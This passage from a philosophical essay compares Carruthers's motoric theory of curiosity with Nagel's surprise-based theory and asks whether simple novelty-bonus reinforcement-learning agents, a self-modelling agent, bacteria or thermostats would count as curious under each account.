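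The theory also explains why people look at things they expect to find horrible, such as the aftermath of a car accident. Dangerous events could produce an especially strong ignorance signal, and resisting the urge to look is unpleasant, like resisting the urge to scratch an itch. People may also expect to learn a lot from looking. Either motive could outweigh the distress they anticipate.

### Curiosity with no outward action

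Suppose a woman lying awake in the dark becomes curious about what, if anything, came before the Big Bang. She does not move, and nothing around her has prompted the thought. Carruthers admits that such cases are harder to explain with a theory based on urges to act.

Carruthers (2025) answers that many actions are mental, including attention, memory search, inner speech and the thoughts that occur while the mind wanders. In *Mental actions*, he compares mind-wandering to strolling through an unfamiliar city. The stroll has no overall goal, but each turn into a new street is an action. Similarly, each change of topic results from an unconscious decision to redirect attention to a thought that seems more relevant than the present one. On the motoric theory, an ignorance signal may also arise among these unconscious thoughts, together with urges to investigate. If they win the competition for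 attention, the woman finds herself curious.

This could explain how curiosity starts without an outside prompt, but the explanation depends on a broad notion of action. Most people feel that their minds wander passively. Carruthers attributes this feeling to common-sense psychology, in which wondering and remembering do not clearly count as actions.

A harder problem is what makes the woman's curiosity be about one thing rather than another. According to *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, the contents of curiosity are representations of investigative actions and their likely consequences. On this view, the cat's urge is about a particular toy because it is an urge to pat that toy. In the dark, the woman might wonder when the Big Bang happened, and a minute later what caused it. Both times she lies still, attends to the Big Bang and searches her memory, but she is curious about different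 things. The obvious difference is the question. Carruthers could say that she asks herself different questions in inner speech, which is a learned action. That would leave the theory unchanged for bees and cats, but it would give questions a part in at least some human curiosity.

The final step, reward from learning, needs more detail as well. Carruthers says in one place that a reduction in the ignorance signal causes the reward. But the cat could presumably reduce the signal by walking away from the toy, since it would no longer have a toy to recognise. If any reduction were rewarding, cats would learn to leave unfamiliar things alone. The reward must therefore come only from learning, so something in the cat has to distinguish learning about the toy from escaping it. A creature with such a mechanism repeats whatever brings it knowledge, which is arguably a way of wanting knowledge.

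### Nagel's argument from surprise

Nagel thinks that it is. Her theory, which she sets out both in the chapter and in her lecture on knowledge and surprise, can be put in four steps:

1. Animals learn mostly by correcting their predictions, so they gain knowledge when events violate their expectations.
2. Surprise works as a reward, so animals come to repeat the kinds of action that have led to it.
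3. Curiosity, the appetite for surprise, therefore leads animals to situations in which they gain knowledge.
4. So curiosity amounts to a desire for knowledge gain. An animal can have this desire without reflecting on its mind, because it only needs to feel surprise.

Some evidence from the brain supports the second step. Neurons release the dopamine that drives learning after surprising experiences of all kinds, not only surprising amounts of food. Nagel also describes experiments by Lau and colleagues (2020), who showed people trivia questions and magic tricks and let them gamble for the answers at the risk of an electric shock. Hungry people could gamble for snacks in the same way. In both cases, stronger cravings led people to accept more risk, and the same reward areas were active. The experiments support treating curiosity as an appetite, but an appetite for answers would produce the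 same results as an appetite for surprise.

An appetite for surprise could explain why rats cross an electrified floor to explore, and so could a reward for learning. An appetite for surprise could also explain why octopuses invent new things to do with plastic toys, since they would be most attracted to actions with unpredictable results.

### Why incurious agents can know things

Nagel argues that curiosity is not the only source of knowledge, which makes it harder to see why animals are curious. Her main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with nothing extra for surprise or novelty. (When it searches ahead, AlphaZero favours moves it has examined less often, but this preference is not part of its reward.) It became better at chess than any human, and Nagel calls it completely incurious.

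Nagel also thinks AlphaZero literally knows which move to make in many positions. On her account, nobody can know something false. Early in training, AlphaZero might give a bad move a high value because it happened to win against a weak opponent, but millions of varied games correct such errors. When the program has settled on ranking one move highest, and that move really is best in this position and similar ones, it has kept the ranking because the ranking is true, which is enough for knowledge on Nagel's account. Some researchers object that a learner must be able to give an explicit justification, but the philosopher Cameron Buckner points out that by that standard children would not learn to walk or talk.

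Chess suits an incurious learner because the whole board is visible and the result comes after about 40 moves a side. But in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, according to the figures Nagel cites, AlphaZero's successor MuZero failed to score any points after a million rounds of training on the game's score alone. Agents given a bonus for unfamiliar screens found many of the rooms even without access to the score. The natural world is more like this game than like chess, since an animal sees little of it at once and may have to do many things in the right order before it eats.

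Exploring can give animals the skills for this in advance. Renner (1988) raised some rats in plain cages and others with wooden toys and sections of tunnel, then chased them around an arena with a noisy remote-controlled car. All the rats had explored the arena beforehand, but only those from the furnished cages escaped through a cardboard ramp within three minutes. The groups differed in what they had been able to explore, not in how curious they were, so the experiment shows that exploration is useful but not that it requires curiosity. A rat in the wild, however, has to seek out such experience for itself, and an appetite for surprise would make it do so.

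### The white-noise screen

An appetite for surprise also has to be more than an appetite for information. Nagel takes an example from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an agent with a camera faces a television showing random black and white dots. The screen is full of information in the technical sense, because every pattern is new and can't be reproduced from a shorter description. A creature that craved only information should never look away. But people find such screens boring, and Schmidhuber explains that this is because they contain no regularities to learn. A dark room is boring because anyone can learn all there is to know about it at once.

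Nagel adds that the dots are not surprising, since a viewer has no particular expectations for them to violate. This is hard to reconcile with her report that monkeys gave up the most juice to learn the result of a gamble when the odds were close to 50–50, which is when they had the least reason to expect either outcome. If surprise requires a definite expectation, the result of an even gamble should not be very surprising either. Shannon's measure of information is consistent with the monkeys' choices. An outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so learning the result of a 50–50 gamble provides 1 bit on average, against about 0.29 bits when the odds are 95 to 5. But by that measure, a screen of 100 random dots provides 100 bits every time it changes, and should be far more attractive than either gamble.

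Nagel could say that the monkeys care about juice and nobody cares about the dots. However, she criticised Carruthers for making curiosity depend on what a creature finds relevant, and this answer would do the same. For coin tosses, she says that learning agents come to prefer actions that make further surprises possible. Someone who clicks a yellow pen also finds out whether that pen gives shocks, and can be surprised later if it stops. This account explains the pens better than the monkeys, because the monkeys could learn nothing about the next gamble from the result of the last one.

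Programmers have met the same difficulty in agents whose reward is their prediction error. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks with experience, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment and remains however much experience the agent has. The random dots produce aleatoric uncertainty, as does a lever that gives rewards at random. Even after an agent has learned everything it can about the dots, it still makes prediction errors, so it keeps being rewarded for watching them.

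Pathak and colleagues (2017) found a partial solution. They trained a network to look at two successive views and work out which action the agent had taken between them, so the network learned to ignore things like leaves moving in the wind. They then rewarded the agent only for errors in predicting the features this network used. The agent ignored white noise and explored large mazes well, but it is still vulnerable to randomness it can cause. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a test in which researchers put a television in a maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. The researchers concluded that such randomness is a real problem, and added that a poor learning algorithm or a limited view can make even an orderly environment unpredictable.

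The agent could be rewarded for improving its predictions instead, which would make the dots worthless. But improvement is difficult to measure, because an agent that looked from a fluttering leaf to a blank wall would suddenly predict much better without having learned anything.

Nagel accepts that an agent can get stuck seeking surprise. She suggests that animals mostly avoid this because they rarely have a way to produce random events, but she concedes that people sometimes get stuck flipping channels. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* indicates that people are more vulnerable than this implies. Participants searched for rewards in an environment with one highly random part that contained none. Those who hoped to find a better reward than they already had kept returning to the random part. They were less drawn to it when their hopes were lower,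 but still somewhat drawn to it even when there was nothing better to find. Novelty-seeking explained their choices better than a search for surprise or information.

Seeking novelty is different from seeking surprise. As *Novelty is not surprise* explains, a person who seeks novelty will head for a place she has seldom visited even when she is certain which action leads there and nothing about the trip will surprise her. The study also found that novelty explained people's exploration better than surprise did. However, participants in both experiments were looking for a reward, and the paper suggests that people asked to draw an accurate map might seek uncertainty instead. The results therefore do not rule out an appetite for surprise in idle curiosity, but they make it a less secure starting point for Nagel. She could substitute novelty, since people can usually learn something from unfamiliar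 places. She would then have to explain again why the white-noise screen is boring, because every pattern on it is novel.

### Proxy and target

Some neuroscientists write that the brain directly detects its own level of knowledge. This sounds wrong if knowledge requires truth, because whether a belief is true usually depends on the world outside the brain. Nagel solves the problem by distinguishing a proxy from a target. In thirst, the proxy is the concentration of ions around neurons in the forebrain, which those neurons measure, and the target is the fluid balance of the whole body. The two change together except in some diseases, so an animal that responds to the proxy normally keeps its fluids in balance. In curiosity, the proxy is surprise and the target is knowledge gain. Strictly speaking, the brain detects only surprise, which an illusion can produce while leaving the animal with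 a false belief.

This explains how curiosity can function to produce knowledge in a creature that cannot check whether it knows. But Carruthers accepts that the function of curiosity is to produce knowledge, so to disagree with him Nagel must also claim that curious animals *want* knowledge.

Thirst does not support that claim, because it involves a third thing besides the proxy and the target, which is the water the animal wants. We would not normally say that a thirsty dog wants its fluids in balance, although that is the function of its thirst. Nagel's conclusion requires knowledge to be what the curious animal wants, as water is in thirst. But if knowledge is to curiosity what fluid balance is to thirst, then knowledge is the function of curiosity, and the animal wants something else, perhaps to look inside the box.

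The dog's behaviour is part of what makes water the object of its desire. If one stream is dry it tries another, and if it laps at a mirage it is not satisfied. A curious animal would similarly seem to want knowledge if it gave up sources of surprise that taught it nothing. The evidence for this is mixed. Infants look away from very unpredictable events, and how long they watch depends partly on how much progress they can make in learning. But the adults who kept visiting the random part of their environment behaved more as if they wanted novelty. In *Curiosity and the dynamics of optimal exploration*, Poli, O'Reilly and colleagues similarly divide existing theories into those that treat curiosity as a desire to know and those that treat it as a drive to learn, and they argue for combining them.

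The reverse case, in which someone gains knowledge without surprise, supports Nagel's conclusion but weakens her argument for it. Suppose a woman is almost sure which actor played a part, looks it up and finds that she was right. She has gone from a good guess to knowledge and her curiosity is satisfied, yet she is hardly surprised. If surprise were the reward, she would be disappointed. Gaining knowledge seems to have satisfied her, which suggests that the reward in people tracks something closer to knowledge than surprise is.

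Surprise is also too general, since someone who is curious about who won a match will not be satisfied by startling news about the weather. Nagel can say that particular actions, such as opening the sports page, become attractive because similar actions have led to surprises before. But then the person is attracted to an investigative action, as on the motoric theory, and it is still unclear why only the result of the match would satisfy them.

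So the fact that surprise is rewarding does not by itself show that the animal wants knowledge. The animal would want knowledge by Haziza's undemanding standard if it could also detect that it lacked some piece of knowledge and reliably act to gain it. Surprise alone does not meet that standard, because it comes after the discovery. Nagel mentions more sophisticated agents that can anticipate that they do not know what an action will lead to. Some learning agents do this by modeling where their own predictions tend to fail, and they would be better candidates for having a desire to know. But they also come closer to the self-monitoring that her theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

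### Two more entry conditions

Carruthers and Nagel would attribute curiosity to much the same animals. Both include rats, monkeys and birds, and both are open to including insects. Carruthers argues that bees could qualify, and Nagel mentions reports of rudimentary curiosity in fruit flies. They disagree about how to describe the motivation of a bee on its first flight around the hive. Nagel would say that the bee has an appetite for gaining knowledge. Carruthers would say that it has an urge to fly in loops, finds the prospect of doing so attractive, and is rewarded by what it learns.

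On the motoric theory, a creature is curious when:

- A signal of its ignorance directly activates investigative actions, which may be innate or learned.
- Forecasts of those actions carry positive value, which the creature can weigh against other things it wants or fears.
- Learning is itself rewarding, so it strengthens the actions that led to it, and the urge to investigate fades as the creature learns.

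On Nagel's theory, a creature is curious when:

- It makes predictions about its environment and corrects them when they fail.
- Surprise works as a reward in its own right, so the creature comes to favour actions that tend to produce it.
- In the environment the creature lives in, surprise generally marks a gain in knowledge.

Whether an agent meets Nagel's last condition depends on its surroundings as well as on the agent itself. The same agent could meet it in a maze and fail it in a maze with a television, without any internal change. In the motoric theory, the surroundings matter less and the order of events matters more. The creature must register its ignorance and feel drawn to investigate before it acts, whereas an appetite for surprise could begin with rewards that arrive only after it acts.

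## Which accounts would count the novelty-bonus agent as curious?

The two agents in the two-arm maze differ in the same way. The reward-bonus agent gets its bonus only after entering an arm, while the choice-bonus agent computes a bonus for each arm before it moves. Some accounts of curiosity would therefore treat them differently.

Of the authors discussed so far, Nagel says the most about learning programs. She describes agents that find surprise rewarding as curious and AlphaZero as incurious, but does not say whether an agent that only counts its visits is curious. For the other accounts, one has to infer the answer from their conditions for curiosity.

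### Could the agent want to know what is in arm B?

On the demanding reading of the desire-to-know view, neither agent is curious, because neither has a concept of knowledge. Each agent stores four numbers and uses a visit count only to calculate a bonus.

The undemanding reading requires a creature to detect whether it knows the answer to some question, and to be motivated to find out when it does not. Haziza holds that curiosity about a thing is always curiosity about some question about it. Someone curious about a game, for example, wants to know something about the game. The agent can therefore be curious about arm B only if there is a question about B whose answer it could come to know. The only such question its table can store an answer to is how much reward B gives.

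In her lecture handout, Nagel extends what she says about AlphaZero to reinforcement learners in general, which "really do gain knowledge" when they keep a value because it is true. The choice-bonus agent is an odd example. The maze contains no outside reward, so the agent's initial value of 0 for B is correct, but only because the programmer happened to start it there. If B had contained a reward of 1, five visits would have raised the value from 0 to 0.97. So if the value is still 0 after five visits, it is 0 because B is empty. On Nagel's account, the agent has gone from a lucky guess to something like knowledge, even though the only number in its memory that has changed is the visit count.

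The best reason to think that the choice-bonus agent meets the undemanding condition is that its count separates tested values from untested ones. The untested value gets the larger bonus, and a visit to B tests it. The agent also does not visit B as a means to a reward. The programmer may have added the bonus to help the agent find more reward in the long run, but the agent has no estimate of how much reward exploring will bring, and it explores even a maze that has none. Similarly, natural selection presumably favoured curiosity because knowledge helps animals survive, but that does not make a cat's curiosity about a box a means to survival.

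However, the agent does not always detect its own ignorance. If the programmer puts a reward at B after the agent has visited it 99 times, the agent no longer knows what B gives, but its bonus for B is only 0.10. A count never goes down, so the agent can register that it has not yet learned something, but not that its knowledge is out of date. The upper-confidence-bound rule would eventually send the agent back to check, but the timing would not depend on whether the arm had changed. The choice-bonus agent therefore arguably meets the condition in a maze that stays the same, but not in one that changes.

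The reward-bonus agent fails in both cases. While it has not learned what B gives, nothing makes it favor B, and it keeps returning to A. If a random move takes it into B, it may return many times, but only because B now has a high value. It would still return if the programmer erased the count before it chose.

### No thought about knowledge, and no question either

The questioning view does not require a curious creature to think about its own knowledge, so it does not rule out either agent for lacking metacognition. But it does require curiosity to have a question as its content, which means the creature must represent a set of possible answers as open.

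The agents' tables contain two alternatives, A and B, but these are actions, not answers to a question. The possible answers to *how much reward does B give* are amounts, and the table holds only one amount for B. An entry of 0 doesn't mark 0.5 or 1 as still possible. Nagel quotes the neuroscientist Peter Dayan's contrast between the two kinds of reinforcement learning. Model-free control works like a command, specifying what to do in each situation, while model-based control draws on facts about the environment and the subject. A list of commands can be long and well adapted without including any candidate answers.

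A defender of the questioning view can make a stronger case with the choice-bonus agent. Its bonus comes from the margin of error of an estimate, so one can read the value plus the bonus as the most that an arm might give. After one visit to A, this maximum is 0.71 for A and 1.00 for B. On this reading, the agent represents a range of amounts that each visit narrows, much as looking into a side passage rules out some layouts of a maze. But the program computes only the top of the range and uses it as a score. It has no operation that rules out one amount and keeps another.

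The difference is clearer in a variant of the monkey's task with two hiding places, arms A and B, exactly one of which contains a reward of 1. A monkey that treats A and B as rival answers to *where is the food* should, on finding A empty, become sure the food is in B and give up more to get into it. The agent also goes to B after finding A empty, and stays at A after finding the reward there, but it isn't reasoning by elimination. B's score is 1.00 whether or not the reward was in A, because only a visit to B can change it. The agent stays at A because A's score has risen to 1.21.

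So the choice-bonus agent does not clearly have a question, and the reward-bonus agent has a weaker claim to one because it never computes the upper limit. Someone could say that the choice-bonus agent implicitly asks what B is like. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* objects to attributing implicit questions to animals, and the same objection would apply here, because the formula already explains every move the agent makes.

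A model-free agent could come closer to having a question if it stored more about each option. In *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*, Wang, Lak and colleagues (2024) propose that two pathways in the brain together estimate an action's average reward and how much that reward varies, while dopamine neurons briefly signal novelty. An agent built this way would represent more than one possible reward for an action without a model of its environment. But a reward can vary even when the agent has no open question about it, because an arm that gives a reward of 0 or 1 at random keeps varying however well the agent knows the odds.

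Having a metarepresentation is not enough for curiosity either. If Shea is right, both agents have one, because their prediction errors are about the accuracy of their stored values. But a Q-learner with no novelty bonus has the same kind of error signal, and it explores only if the programmer adds randomness.

### Does a visit count represent ignorance?

Carruthers's explanation of the cat's *not known* signal gives three conditions for representing ignorance: the signal must track ignorance, the creature must use it to investigate, and the creature must have the signal because it tracks ignorance and is used this way.

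The bonus for arm B normally tracks ignorance, falling from 1.00 before the first visit to 0.45 after the fourth. But the count tracks visits rather than learning. If the programmer set the learning rate to 0, the agent could enter B 99 times without learning anything, and the bonus would still fall to 0.10. This suggests a first-order reading, on which the count represents only how often the agent has been in B.

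*Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* reserves "metacognition" for control that uses a representation of some property of a cognitive process. Whether the two-arm agents meet this definition depends on what their count represents. It could represent the number of visits to an arm, which is a property of the agent's behavior, or the number of observations behind an estimate, which is a property of the estimate. These numbers are always equal in the two-arm agents, so the count tracks both, and tracking alone can't settle which one it represents.

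How the agent uses the count can help show what the count is about. A delivery robot might keep the same count to work out how far it has driven, and nobody would say that count was about the robot's ignorance. The choice-bonus agent uses its count to decide how far to rely on an estimate. The less data there is behind a value, the more the agent adds to it, which leads to a visit that provides more data. This favours the reading on which the count is about the estimate.

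The reward-bonus agent, by contrast, uses its count to set the size of a reward for a visit it has already made. This reward sends the agent back to places that were recently new, where there may be more to learn, but never to the arm it has no data about. The same number in memory can therefore be a fair candidate for an ignorance signal in the other agent but a poor one in this agent.

### A designed function in place of an evolved one

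The remaining condition is harder for any machine to meet. The cat presumably has its signal because investigating unfamiliar things helped its ancestors. Theories of this kind usually explain content by a process of selection, such as evolution or learning, and neither process produced the formula 1/√(N + 1). A programmer chose it because an estimate's margin of error shrinks in that proportion. The link between the count and the agent's ignorance helps explain why the agent has the bonus, but only through the programmer's reasoning.

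We accept this sort of explanation for instruments. A fuel gauge represents the level in the tank because an engineer built it to. Human brains seem to contain something like the programmer's bonus. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, people chose between options for reward, and the model that best fitted their choices gave unfamiliar options a higher starting value than ones they had seen beforehand. The bonus correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in processing reward. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* describes a version closer to the choice bonus, in which an option gets extra value if the person has never met it before. This takes less computation than the upper-confidence-bound rule because it does not require a precise estimate of uncertainty. If such a bonus in a person's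 brain can be about her ignorance, it would be odd for the same calculation in a machine to be about nothing merely because somebody programmed it.

One objection is that identical machines can have designers with different purposes. Suppose a second programmer wants a robot to spread wear evenly over a factory floor, and adds 1/√(N + 1) to the value of each route. Her program could match the choice-bonus agent line by line. If the designer's purpose determines what a program represents, one program represents ignorance and the other represents wear, although they make the same moves. But two species could also have evolved the same circuit for different reasons, so the example is a problem for anyone who explains what a system represents by its history, whether or not that history involves a designer.

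The philosopher Cameron Buckner, as Nagel reports, holds that a representation's content is what it would indicate at the end of its most likely course of revision. This account, which doesn't rely on history, works well for an agent's value estimates, because experience keeps moving them towards the real reward. But it doesn't support the idea that the count is about ignorance, because nothing corrects the count. It goes up by 1 after every visit, whatever the agent has learned.

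A programmer could also choose the bonus weight by selection. Suppose she runs a thousand copies of the choice-bonus agent in mazes with hidden rewards, gives each copy a different weight between −1 and 1, and keeps the copies that collect the most reward. The survivors will tend to have positive weights, because a positive weight sends an agent to arms it knows too little about. They would then have the bonus for much the same reason as the cat has its signal. It is hard to believe that a survivor represents its ignorance while an identical agent, whose programmer typed in the same weight because she understood why it works, does not. A designed function can plausibly replace an evolved one here, as long as the designer chose the formula because it tracks ignorance. The visit count tracks ignorance crudely and cannot improve, but it would have the same weaknesses if it had evolved.

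### Feelings, urges and surprise

Proust and Goupil's theory excludes both agents. The choice-bonus agent does something like monitoring its need for information, but it does not predict how much it could gain by exploring. An arm that produces only random noise gets the same bonus as an informative arm with the same count. The agent's formula is also fixed, whereas Proust thinks creatures learn which cues to trust. Neither agent has anything that could plausibly be a feeling.

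The motoric theory has the fewest conceptual requirements, and the two agents meet different parts of it. The choice-bonus agent has a signal that makes an unfamiliar option more attractive before it chooses. It can also weigh that attraction against other things. If the maze had a resting place that was worth 0.2 and never received a bonus, the agent would keep visiting the arms until it had entered each about 25 times, and then rest. But it gets no reward for learning, so no way of investigating becomes more attractive to it. For example, it would not learn to turn corners after finding that turning one led somewhere new.

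The reward-bonus agent could learn to do that, because the bonus from the new place would raise the value of the turn that led there. But it lacks a signal that prompts it to investigate. On the motoric theory, then, neither agent is curious.

A programmer could put the bonus in both places. In the two-arm maze, this combined agent enters A four times because the novelty reward makes A attractive. By the fifth trial, A's total score has fallen to 0.99, just below B's 1.00, so the agent tries B. This agent would meet most of the motoric conditions, but it is rewarded for being somewhere rarely visited rather than for learning, and it does not predict what an action will look or feel like. The lack of prediction may not be serious, since *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* also allows value to attach to an urge itself.

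Nagel's theory favours the reward-bonus agent instead. She mentions visit counts when describing how programmers add curiosity to an agent, but thinks they best suit small worlds where states recur. She prefers a reward for surprise because, unlike counts, it doesn't require the program to check its memory each time the agent explores. Read strictly, however, her theory excludes the reward-bonus agent, because it gets its reward for rarity rather than surprise. The agent has prediction errors (+1.00 on its first visit to A, +0.21 on its second and −0.03 on its third), but, like AlphaZero's, they don't serve as rewards.

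Studies of human exploration give some reason to think that novelty could replace surprise in Nagel's theory. If it could, the novelty-bonus agent would come close to being curious. Its habit of returning to arm A might not count against it, since Nagel describes checking a usually empty mailbox as a habit of curiosity that a very occasional surprise can sustain. But a mailbox sometimes contains a new letter, while arm A only becomes less novel.

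The choice-bonus agent has a weaker claim to curiosity on Nagel's theory, because it gets no reward for novelty or surprise. AlphaZero's preference for less-examined moves when it searches ahead is effectively a choice bonus. Nagel does not discuss this preference, but her verdict on AlphaZero implies that such a bonus is not enough for curiosity.

| Account | Reward-bonus agent | Choice-bonus agent | Basis of the verdict |
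|---|---|---|---|
| Desire to know, demanding reading | No | No | Inferred |
| Desire to know, undemanding reading | No | Arguably, if the maze does not change | Inferred from Haziza's standard |
| Questioning view | No | Not clearly, because a score is not a set of answers | Inferred |
| Ignorance signal (needed for curiosity but not sufficient) | No | Yes, if a designer can supply the function | Inferred from Carruthers's test |
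| Metacognitive feeling | No | No | Inferred |
| Motoric theory | No, it has a reward but no prior signal | No, it has a signal but no reward for learning | Inferred |
| Nagel's theory | Only if novelty can stand in for surprise | No | Inferred from Nagel's stated verdicts on surprise-driven agents and AlphaZero |

### What still drives the agent when learning stops?

A thought experiment separates the two roles that novelty can play. Both agents visit A once. We then permanently fix their values and counts and observe where they go.

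The reward-bonus agent has a value of 0.50 for A and 0 for B, so it enters A on every trial. The novelty bonus no longer affects it, and the agent would behave the same way if the programmer deleted the formula. Novelty shaped its preference for A, but the agent now acts out of ordinary habit, no different from a habit produced by food.

The choice-bonus agent has scores of 0.71 for A and 1.00 for B, so it enters B on every trial. Its count for B is frozen, so B never becomes familiar and the agent cannot stop. If the programmer deleted the bonus, both arms would score 0 and the agent would lose its preference for B. The frozen agent is therefore still responding to something it has not sampled. If Carruthers is right about the cat, a drug that blocked all new learning should have a similar effect, and the cat would still approach the unfamiliar toy but investigate it for longer than usual.

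The programmer can also freeze only the values and let the counting continue. The choice-bonus agent then alternates between the arms as it did before, which confirms that its exploration never depended on what it learned about reward. The reward-bonus agent still goes to A.

In a larger world, a frozen reward-bonus agent may look much more curious than this. Suppose a robot has trained with a novelty reward in hundreds of buildings, where opening doors usually led to new rooms. Once frozen, it will still open doors in a building it has never seen. To tell whether it is responding to what it has not seen or just to doors, one could watch whether it reopens a door it closed a moment ago. A robot controlled by a simple table of values, or by a network that responds only to the current image, would open that door as readily as a new one.

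The result could be different if the robot has a working memory that stays active when learning stops. Training might then have produced an internal signal for rooms the robot has not yet entered on this visit, because responding to that signal brought more novelty. Such a robot could leave the familiar door shut and try the next one. Its ignorance signal would have emerged without anyone designing it, and the novelty reward's only role would have been to create that signal. So the verdict on the reward-bonus agent in the maze does not apply to every agent trained with a novelty reward.

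### An agent that predicts its own mistakes

A visit count records only that the agent has been somewhere. In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) gave an agent a signal about its own predictions. The agent moves around a simulated room, can push or twist nearby objects that are in view, and gets no outside reward. One neural network, the world-model, learns how the agent's actions change what it sees. In the version that did best overall, the world-model predicts which action was taken from images before and after it. Another network, the self-model, learns to predict how large the world-model's error will be.

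At each step, the agent chooses an action as follows:

1. For each action *a* under consideration, the self-model gives the probability p_i(c) that the world-model's error will have size *c* at each future step *i*.
2. The program adds up the expected errors: σ(a) = Σ_i Σ_c c · p_i(c).
3. The agent picks an action with a probability proportional to exp(β σ(a)), where β sets how strongly it favours large errors.
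4. The world-model learns from what happens, and the self-model learns from the error that the world-model actually made.

Suppose there are only two actions, β is 1, and the expected errors add up to 3 for turning towards a block and 1 for turning away. The agent will turn towards the block about 88% of the time.

The agent first learned to predict the effects of its own movement, and its world-model's errors fell. The errors rose again when it began to seek out objects, which are harder to predict. It had an object within reach in 61.1% of frames, compared with 0.4% for a control that trained the same kind of world-model but acted at random. With two objects in the room, an agent that predicted its errors 40 steps ahead brought them together and interacted with both, while one that predicted only five steps ahead did not. On the harder test scenes, the exploring agent correctly inferred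 the forces applied to an object 51.1% of the time, against 42.1% for the control. Haber and colleagues then used the visual part of each world-model to tell 16 shapes apart, with 28.5% accuracy for the exploring agent and 12.3% for the control.

They describe the self-model as representing "the agent's awareness of its own internal state", and contrast their more explicitly model-based design with earlier model-free ones. Whether or not "awareness" is the right word, the self-model passes the test for representing ignorance more convincingly than a visit count does, because it tracks where another part of the agent will fail rather than where the agent has been. The agent uses the self-model's predictions to choose actions that give the world-model something to learn from. Training corrects the self-model whenever it predicts an error wrongly, which keeps its predictions accurate. The self-model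 would also do well on Buckner's theory, since further revision would most likely bring its predictions closer to the world-model's real errors.

Of the stricter conditions, this agent comes closest to meeting the desire-to-know view on its undemanding reading. It can detect in advance that it does not know what will happen, and it acts in ways that usually lead it to find out. But it has no concept of knowledge, and it does not connect errors with seeing, forgetting or what another agent might know. Its metacognition is therefore close to what Carruthers calls model-free, even though the agent contains something called a self-model and is, in reinforcement learning terms, more model-based than its predecessors.

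The novelty-bonus agent is also closer to having a question than the two-arm agents are. Its world-model assigns probabilities to the actions that could have produced a change, and those actions are possible answers to the question *what did I just do?* But the agent is motivated to reach situations where its predictions will be wrong, which is different from wanting to settle any particular question.

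The main obstacle to calling its motivation a desire to know is that the agent can keep making errors where there is nothing to learn. A television that changes channel at random could trap this agent too, because the self-model would correctly predict large errors. Haber and colleagues found a simpler case in their own room. When the agent presses an object straight into the floor, the object stays still however hard the agent pushes, so the agent cannot infer the force from the images. They adopted a technique meant to reduce this problem but could not tell whether it had fully worked. One of their controls also suggests that the agent pursues errors more directly than knowledge. With the visual part of its world-model fixed at random settings, it still sought out objects in 47.9% of frames, but it inferred the forces correctly only 33.1% of the time.

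An agent would do better if it also estimated how much it could learn. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) let people explore unfamiliar environments containing learnable sequences with varying amounts of noise. They fitted a reinforcement-learning model that tracked both the errors people expected to make and the learning opportunities they planned to seek. An agent with both estimates could expect large errors from the television and still ignore it. It would then have counterparts of both kinds of monitoring in Proust and Goupil's theory, but not of the feeling.

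Engineers have kept working on both halves of Haber and colleagues' design. *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) gives a curious agent a world-model made of small, independent modules that compete to predict what will happen next. *Predictive metacognition* (2026) proposes a framework for self-monitoring in language models, based on how the brain detects its own errors and conflicts. Such monitoring could supply an ignorance signal, but a system also needs to be drawn to investigate when the signal is active.

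Philosophers writing about curiosity in 2025 and 2026 have focused more on people and animals than on machines. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, for example, does not consider artificial agents. Smith (2025) argues in *Curiosity and Mental Search* that people are often curious about questions whose answers they already know, and that this is appropriate because it helps them retrieve the answer from memory. Trying to recall an actor's name is an example. This kind of curiosity depends on a gap between having an answer and being able to retrieve it. The agents in the two-arm maze have no such gap, because they can look up any stored value in a single step.

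## Is the low bar too low, or the high bar too high?

A program that stores four numbers arguably meets the undemanding condition for wanting to know, and some readers will take this as a reason to reject the condition. They may object that it would make almost anything that reacts to its surroundings curious, including a bacterium, a thermostat and an agent that explores at random. The undemanding accounts exclude all three, but they have more trouble excluding machines that are only slightly more complicated.

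### What do the undemanding accounts let in?

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line for about a second at a time. If the water contains more food than it did a few seconds ago, the bacterium keeps going for longer. Otherwise it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It responds to the amount of food, not to whether it knows anything. It therefore has no ignorance signal, so neither the motoric theory nor the undemanding desire-to-know view counts it as curious. Nagel's theory also seems to exclude it. Comparing the present with the recent past is a little like checking a prediction, but a sudden drop in food is as surprising as a sudden rise, and only the rise keeps the bacterium on course.

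The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, is a harder case. Kidd and Hayden describe how it explores a new dish locally for about 15 minutes, then abruptly makes large movements in a new direction. This search gives the worm information about food as well as food itself, and three neurons could be enough to control the search. They add that researchers do not usually call such behaviour curiosity. Haziza could say that the worm seeks the information only to eat, but it is hard to think of any worm behaviour that would show this.

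An ordinary thermostat doesn't count as curious under any of the accounts, because it detects cold rather than ignorance. Nagel describes random exploration as uncurious, and it doesn't count as curious under the other accounts either, because a random explorer is as likely to test an option it knows well as one it has never tried.

Suppose, however, that a battery-powered thermostat saves energy by measuring the temperature only when its last reading is ten minutes old. An engineer gave it a timer that advances as the reading becomes less reliable and then triggers a new one. The timer passes the test for an ignorance signal about as well as a visit count does. The thermostat even comes close to wanting to know how warm the room is. The choice-bonus agent did not count as exploring for the sake of reward because it has no estimate of what exploring will bring, and by the same reasoning the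 thermostat does not take readings for the sake of heating. The undemanding condition can exclude the thermostat only by requiring that the creature be *motivated* to find out, but it does not specify what that takes.

A different program for the two-arm maze could count as curious under Nagel's theory. It would predict the outside reward in each arm and treat the size of its errors as its own reward. If the contents of the arms never changed, surprise would mark a gain in knowledge, and the program would meet all three of her conditions while storing only four numbers. Nagel might well accept this, since she already calls surprise-driven agents curious, and the program's small size alone is not a good enough reason to disagree.

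### Four ways to raise the bar

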